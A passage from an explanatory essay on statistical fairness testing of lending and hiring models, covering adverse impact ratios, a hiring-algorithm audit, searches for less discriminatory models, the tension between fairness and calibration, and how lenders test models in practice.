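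Schmidt's practice avoids much of this. He and his co-authors add a significance test, call their thresholds suggestions, and treat a disparity as the start of an inquiry into business need and alternatives. But in the 2018 paper's procedure, the tester asks about validity and alternatives only after finding a practically significant difference, so whether that inquiry happens still depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, the tester would look for a fairer version of a model with an AIR of 0.79 but not of one with an AIR of 0.81, although no lending rule separates them.

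Raghavan and Kim focus on the statistics, comparing two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, one with 100 applicants of each sex and one with 10. Both have an AIR of 0.67, but if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have shown a disadvantage to men instead. SolasAI's significance test addresses this sensitivity to small numbers. It would flag neither firm, since even the larger one has a z of only 1.6.

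Their example on selectivity is harder to answer. An employer that hires 2% of White applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants has an AIR of 0.75 and fails the four-fifths rule. An employer that hires 90% and 73% has an AIR of 0.81 and passes, though its gap is 17 percentage points, compared with half a point at the first employer. SolasAI's minimum gap can keep the first employer from being flagged, but the software still doesn't flag the second because it requires a low AIR as well as a large gap. An AIR threshold of 0.90 would flag the second employer, and so would a separate limit on the ME.

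Raghavan and Kim also observe that courts weigh the size of a gap and its statistical significance together, without a fixed rule. The 2018 paper's reference to a threshold "set by a court or regulator" therefore makes the law sound more certain than it is. A company screening many models needs some fixed number, but it should expect a judge to consider more than whether a model meets it.

### Both tests on deployed hiring algorithms

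*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied both statistical and practical significance to algorithms that employers were using. The researchers obtained 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had screened between December 2018 and December 2022, from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation.

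They classified a position as having adverse impact on a racial group if the group's recommendation rate was less than 0.8 times that of the most recommended group and z was at least 1.96. This is close to SolasAI's rule with an AIR threshold of 0.80 and no minimum gap. They analysed only applicants who had reported their race, about 40% of the total, and only positions with at least 30 such applicants.

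Across all positions together, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, for an AIR of 0.90. That passes the four-fifths rule comfortably, and earlier research from pymetrics had reported the same conclusion. The position-by-position results were different:

| Group | Positions tested | With adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
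| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with *q* at 5%. It removes most of the positions with apparent adverse impact on Hispanic applicants but leaves more than half of those affecting Black applicants, so chance is a poor explanation for the results for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues use the corrected figures as their main result, but add that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in practice, since the EEOC can choose to investigate the employers with the worst numbers.

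The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, or about 40,000. If the models had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most recommended group, about 11,500 more of their applications would have gone forward. The equivalent increase for Asian applicants is about 29,300.

Pooling can hide a disparity as well as create one. A model that favours Black applicants for one job can offset another that disfavours them for a different job, making the overall AIR look acceptable. US employment guidelines already call for analysis by job, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors of screening software do the same. They think their figures understate the problem, because many applicants did not report their race and the smallest positions dropped out of the analysis. They did not test whether the games predict job performance,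 which an employer would have to show to justify the disparities in court.

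## What the tests miss in complex models

The AIR, the SMD and the ME can measure a disparity in any model's outputs, but they cannot show which inputs produce it or whether the predictions are right. Their results also depend on the data and the groups the tester chooses.

### Tracing a disparity to its cause

A linear model multiplies each variable by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The gap between two groups' average scores is therefore a sum with one term for each variable:

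gap = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + ...

Here *w* is a variable's weight and *d* is the difference between the groups' averages for that variable. Suppose a lender's model gives a credit score a weight of 0.5 and income, in thousands of dollars, a weight of 1. If Black applicants average 40 points less on the credit score and $5,000 less in income, the gap is 20 + 5, or 25 points. The credit score accounts for four-fifths of it, so an analyst knows which variable to try replacing.

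This breakdown fails when the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose a model gives extra points only to applicants who have both a savings account and a long phone contract. In each racial group, half the applicants have a savings account and half have a long contract, so neither variable alone is correlated with race. But half the White applicants have both and get the points, while no Black applicant has both. Schmidt and colleagues say that compliance teams typically review variables one by one for correlations with race, so they would find nothing wrong here.

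An analyst therefore has to consider combinations of variables. With 30 variables, each either in the model or out of it, there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible sets. Regulators worried that banks would not have the resources to search them. The 2018 paper concedes that if banks lacked those resources, machine learning might turn out more discriminatory than the simpler models it replaced.

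Schmidt and his co-authors respond partly with explanation methods. One, K-LIME, sorts customers into clusters and fits a simple linear model to the complex model's predictions within each cluster. They also use variable importance measures, which rank the inputs by their influence on the predictions. But a variable can strongly influence predictions without contributing to a racial gap if its values are distributed the same way in both groups.

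Shapley values, which Hall and colleagues include in their survey of explanation methods, come closer to what a tester needs. They divide the difference between each prediction and a baseline among the inputs. Averaging these shares by group splits the gap in scores much as the linear formula does. However, when variables act in combination, the method divides their joint effect by a mathematical convention. The lender also can't use the shares to determine what would happen if it removed one variable and retrained the model, because the new model might rely more on the others. It has to build the new model to find out.

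### Searching for a less discriminatory model

With a traditional model, Schmidt and Stephens write, the only way to find a less discriminatory alternative is to add or drop variables. Machine learning offers several more:

- **Changing hyperparameters**, the settings that control how an algorithm learns, such as the depth of its decision trees. Schmidt and Stephens report that this reduces disparity in many cases, but not all.
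- **Adversarial de-biasing**, which trains a second model to guess each customer's race, sex or age from the first model's predictions. The first model learns to predict default while making those guesses harder.
- **Regularization**, which in this context adds a penalty for disparity to the measure of error that the algorithm tries to minimize.

They illustrate regularization with a decision tree that tries two places to split applicants by credit score. A split at 600 correctly classifies 75% of defaulters and non-defaulters, with an AIR of 0.65. A split at 700 classifies 73% correctly, with an AIR of 0.79. A simple version of the penalty would have the algorithm minimize

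share of wrong predictions + λ × (1 − AIR)

where λ is the weight the lender gives to disparity. The total is 0.25 + 0.35λ at 600 and 0.27 + 0.21λ at 700, so the algorithm chooses 700 if λ is more than about 0.14. Schmidt and Stephens think the trade is probably worthwhile. It costs 20 extra mistakes per 1,000 people, and the new AIR is still just short of 0.80.

The figures are hypothetical, and the direction of the change is unusual. If the split were the lender's only rule, raising it from 600 to 700 would make the lender more selective, which normally lowers the AIR when the protected group has lower scores. The example makes more sense if the tree then splits on other variables, so some people below 700 can still get a loan.

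The larger difficulty is legal, because adversarial de-biasing and a disparity penalty both use people's protected status during training. Two years later, Hall, Schmidt and colleagues warned that such methods were unlikely to be acceptable in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally bars lenders from considering protected status in a credit decision, arguably even to make the decision fairer. Outside mortgages, lenders also usually don't have data on applicants' protected status.

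Hall and colleagues consider searches over variables and hyperparameters safer because they extend what lenders already do. Their example is an evolutionary search, which generates many models, keeps those with the best combinations of accuracy and disparity, and varies them to produce more. The models do not use protected status. The lender uses it only to compare finished models, and can then choose the fairest one that is accurate enough.

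In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove that an equally useful set of decisions with no gap in approval rates exists unless the original model is already extremely accurate. They measure usefulness as the share of good borrowers approved minus a weighted share of bad borrowers approved. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, in which 90 and 70 would repay. With equal weights, a perfect model scores 1. By their formula, an equally useful set of decisions with no gap exists for models scoring up to 0.875, and credit models generally score far lower than that.

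The proof assumes that someone knows who will repay, so it does not guarantee that a lender can build such a model from the data it has. Laufer and colleagues also show that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But under the same generous assumptions, a lender can efficiently get very close to that model, so the billion combinations are a weak reason not to search.

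### Equal approvals and accurate predictions

A model can have an AIR of 1 and still work better for one group than the other. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, imagine a lender that uses an excellent risk score for one group and coin flips for the other. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 50 of whom would repay, and the lender approves 50 from each group. In the first group, all 50 good borrowers get loans. In the second, about 25 do, and about 25 loans go to people who will default. The AIR is 1 because both groups have a 50% approval rate.

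Caro and colleagues use the term "differential validity" for this difference in predictive quality, and measure it by comparing approval rates among applicants who would repay. They consider it a real problem because credit scores are less accurate for minority applicants, who tend to have shorter or thinner credit histories. As a result, lenders reject some creditworthy applicants and give other applicants loans they can't afford. They also note that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's stated purpose is to make credit equally available to "all credit-worthy customers", which suggests that accuracy should count too.

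Adding accuracy to the test brings in the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues identified. Their result concerns three conditions for a model that predicts default:

1. **Calibration.** Among people with a predicted risk of 20%, 20% default in each group.
2. **Balance for defaulters.** People who default have the same average predicted risk in each group.
3. **Balance for non-defaulters.** People who repay have the same average predicted risk in each group.

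Let *p* be a group's default rate, *a* the average predicted risk of its defaulters and *b* that of its non-defaulters. Calibration makes the group's average predicted risk equal its default rate:

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *p*

This rearranges to *b* = *p*(1 − *a* + *b*). If both groups have the same *a* and *b* but different default rates, the equation can hold for both only if the bracket is zero. Then *b* is 0 and *a* is 1, which means the model predicts perfectly. Otherwise, *a* or *b* must differ between the groups. With default rates of 10% and 20%, and an average predicted risk of 40% for defaulters in both groups, calibration forces the averages for non-defaulters to be 6.7% and 15%, so people who repay have a higher predicted risk on average if they belong to the group with more defaults.

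Equal outcomes conflict with calibration as well. A calibrated model's average prediction for each group equals that group's default rate, so the SMD can't be zero when the default rates differ.

Hall and colleagues still prefer the outcome measures that courts generally use, and an invented example shows the risk they see in choosing models by error rates. Two models treat White applicants identically but differ in their decisions on Black applicants:

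| Applicants | Approved among those who would repay | Approved among those who would default | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, either model | 81 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 83% |
| Black, first model | 56 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 71% |
| Black, second model | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 69% |

The second model has equal error rates for the two groups, but its ME is 14 points, compared with 12 for the first. It also approves seven more creditworthy Black applicants and nine fewer who would default. A lender worried about a lawsuit might prefer the first model, but Black applicants do not seem better off with it. Caro and colleagues accept that the two goals can conflict and want regulators to weigh both.

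Schmidt's own mortgage experiment contains a similar case. *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow with Focus on Interpretable Models* reports that the neural network classified 70% of Black borrowers correctly, compared with 65% for the boosted trees. The network also wrongly predicted high-priced loans for a slightly smaller share of the Black borrowers who had ordinary loans, but its AIR was worse than that of the boosted trees. It classified 86% of White borrowers correctly, so a large accuracy gap also remained.

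An audit of real loans shows how a pricing model can make errors that comparing outcomes would miss. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined 79,251 personal loans that an online lending platform made in 2019. They reasoned that if the platform had priced risk correctly, loans to each group should have been about equally profitable. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. The results suggest that the platform charged Black borrowers too little for their risk and women too much.

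Coots and colleagues attribute this partly to a model that underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. The platform withheld its own risk score, so they tested a model they had built from the same inputs. Adding race and sex as inputs to their model would correct the errors but break fair lending law.

SolasAI's residual SMD is suited to this kind of error. It compares the groups' average residuals, the differences between actual and predicted outcomes, instead of their average predictions, so it should detect a model that systematically overestimates women's risk. It would not detect the coin-flip lender's problem if the predictions for each group were right on average, because the errors would cancel out. To detect that problem, a user needs the true positive rate, which SolasAI also offers.

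These measures all require the true outcome, which is often unavailable. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The recorded outcome can also be biased, for instance when an employer trains a model on its own past hiring decisions. Raghavan and Kim say outcome measures have the advantage of being unaffected by such biased records. This is a good reason for a lender to keep the AIR even if it adds measures of accuracy.

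### Passing the test without reducing the disparity

Besides choosing a convenient cut-off, Raghavan and Kim describe several ways to game a fairness measure without changing the model. Suppose a model approves 60% of White applicants and 400 of 1,000 Black applicants in the test data, for an AIR of 0.67. If the developer adds 500 well-qualified Black applicants to the test data and the model approves them all, the Black approval rate becomes 900 out of 1,500 and the AIR rises to 1, even though the model treats real applicants the same as before.

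A developer can also use a smaller data set, in which a disparity is less likely to be statistically significant. SolasAI's rule never flags a disparity that isn't significant. A company can sometimes choose the comparison pool too. When a recruiting site recommends ten people for a job, the company could compare them with everyone on the site, with people in the same industry or only with people who have certain qualifications.

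A lender can also unintentionally overestimate how much a model reduces disparity. If it compares 100 models on the same data and picks the one with the smallest disparity, part of that model's advantage is probably luck. Laufer and colleagues give the extreme example of a rule that memorizes the correct answer for every past applicant and approves every new one. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it. They conclude that an alternative should count as less discriminatory only if one can reasonably expect it to perform well on people it has not yet scored.

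They tested how well a simple search meets that standard. They trained 10,000 versions of each model by resampling the training data or changing the random seed, then repeatedly drew up to 100 versions and chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on a second set of data. They used a third set to check whether the improvement lasted. It lasted on a data set for predicting who earns more than $50,000, where the gap shrank by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees and by about 1 point for random forests, which combine many trees. The random forests also became slightly more useful, but resampling made logistic regression less useful. On a much smaller German credit data set, where the initial gap was tiny, the search produced no significant reduction.

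Even in the successful random forest search with resampling, the chosen model was the fairest of the 100 on new data only 37% of the time. An honest lender will often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, so Laufer and colleagues caution against punishing companies for doing so.

SolasAI recommends testing a model before use and monitoring it afterwards. Monitoring is a good defence against curated test data, since a company cannot choose its real applicants as easily as its test data. It also catches changes over time. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model that passes in New York may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later, because the applicants are different.

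### Groups within groups

Testing race and sex separately can miss a disparity that affects only some combinations. Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applications from four groups. It approves 70% of White women and Black men, but 50% of White men and Black women. The approval rate is 60% for each race and each sex, so the AIR is 1 for both race and sex. Yet the approval rate for Black women is 0.71 times the rate for White women.

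Schmidt and his co-authors acknowledge intersectional risks in the discussion section of their 2020 paper, but they report their mortgage results separately for race and sex. The examples in SolasAI's documentation also separate the two. The software accepts any group the user defines, so a user can add a column for Black women. But this smaller group will need a larger disparity to reach statistical significance, and reducing one group's disparity may increase another's.

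### What lenders do in practice

For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how American lenders test their models. The sample did not include small lenders or state regulators, and the interviews took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the effects test from Regulation B. Participants described using the AIR, the SMD and the ME, and considering both statistical and practical significance. In that respect, Schmidt's methods are close to common practice.

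The participants had no common thresholds, which they blamed on the lack of guidance from regulators. One lender compared its model's predictions with each group's historical default rate and considered the risk low if the model did not widen the existing gap. Another often skipped statistical testing for models that used ordinary credit data, because it expected it could justify them.

Most participants said they mainly looked for alternatives by dropping one variable at a time and retraining the model. With 30 variables, that tests 30 of the billion possible sets. If two variables carry nearly the same information, it can also miss their effect, because dropping either one changes little when the model can rely on the other. Several participants considered the method outdated for machine learning. A few lenders built thousands of candidate models, and one engineer had found a form of adversarial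 training far more effective. But many lenders avoided such methods for the legal reasons that Hall and colleagues give. Black and colleagues think the lenders overestimate the legal risk.

Lenders use a firewall between model builders and fairness testers to keep race out of their models, but it causes further problems. One engineer described builders who learned they had to change a model but were not allowed to see the results that showed why. Another lender let builders check for bias with an automated tool, but limited the number of runs so they could not use it to infer applicants' race.

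The most heated disputes were about how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce disparities. Some lenders accepted a loss of 1% or 2%, while others accepted none. One vendor had heard modelers argue that a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure was meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why a similar loss was unacceptable when it would reduce a disparity.

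Schmidt and colleagues describe the decision as much simpler in the 2018 paper. If an alternative reduces disparate impact and maintains the model's quality, they write, the bank "is required to adopt that model". Interview participants described adoption as a business decision in which executives could reject the fair lending team's advice and accept the legal risk. Executives also had the final say on what counted as maintaining quality. A lender that tolerates no loss of accuracy would reject Schmidt and Stephens's move from 600 to 700, even though it raises the AIR from 0.65 to 0.79.
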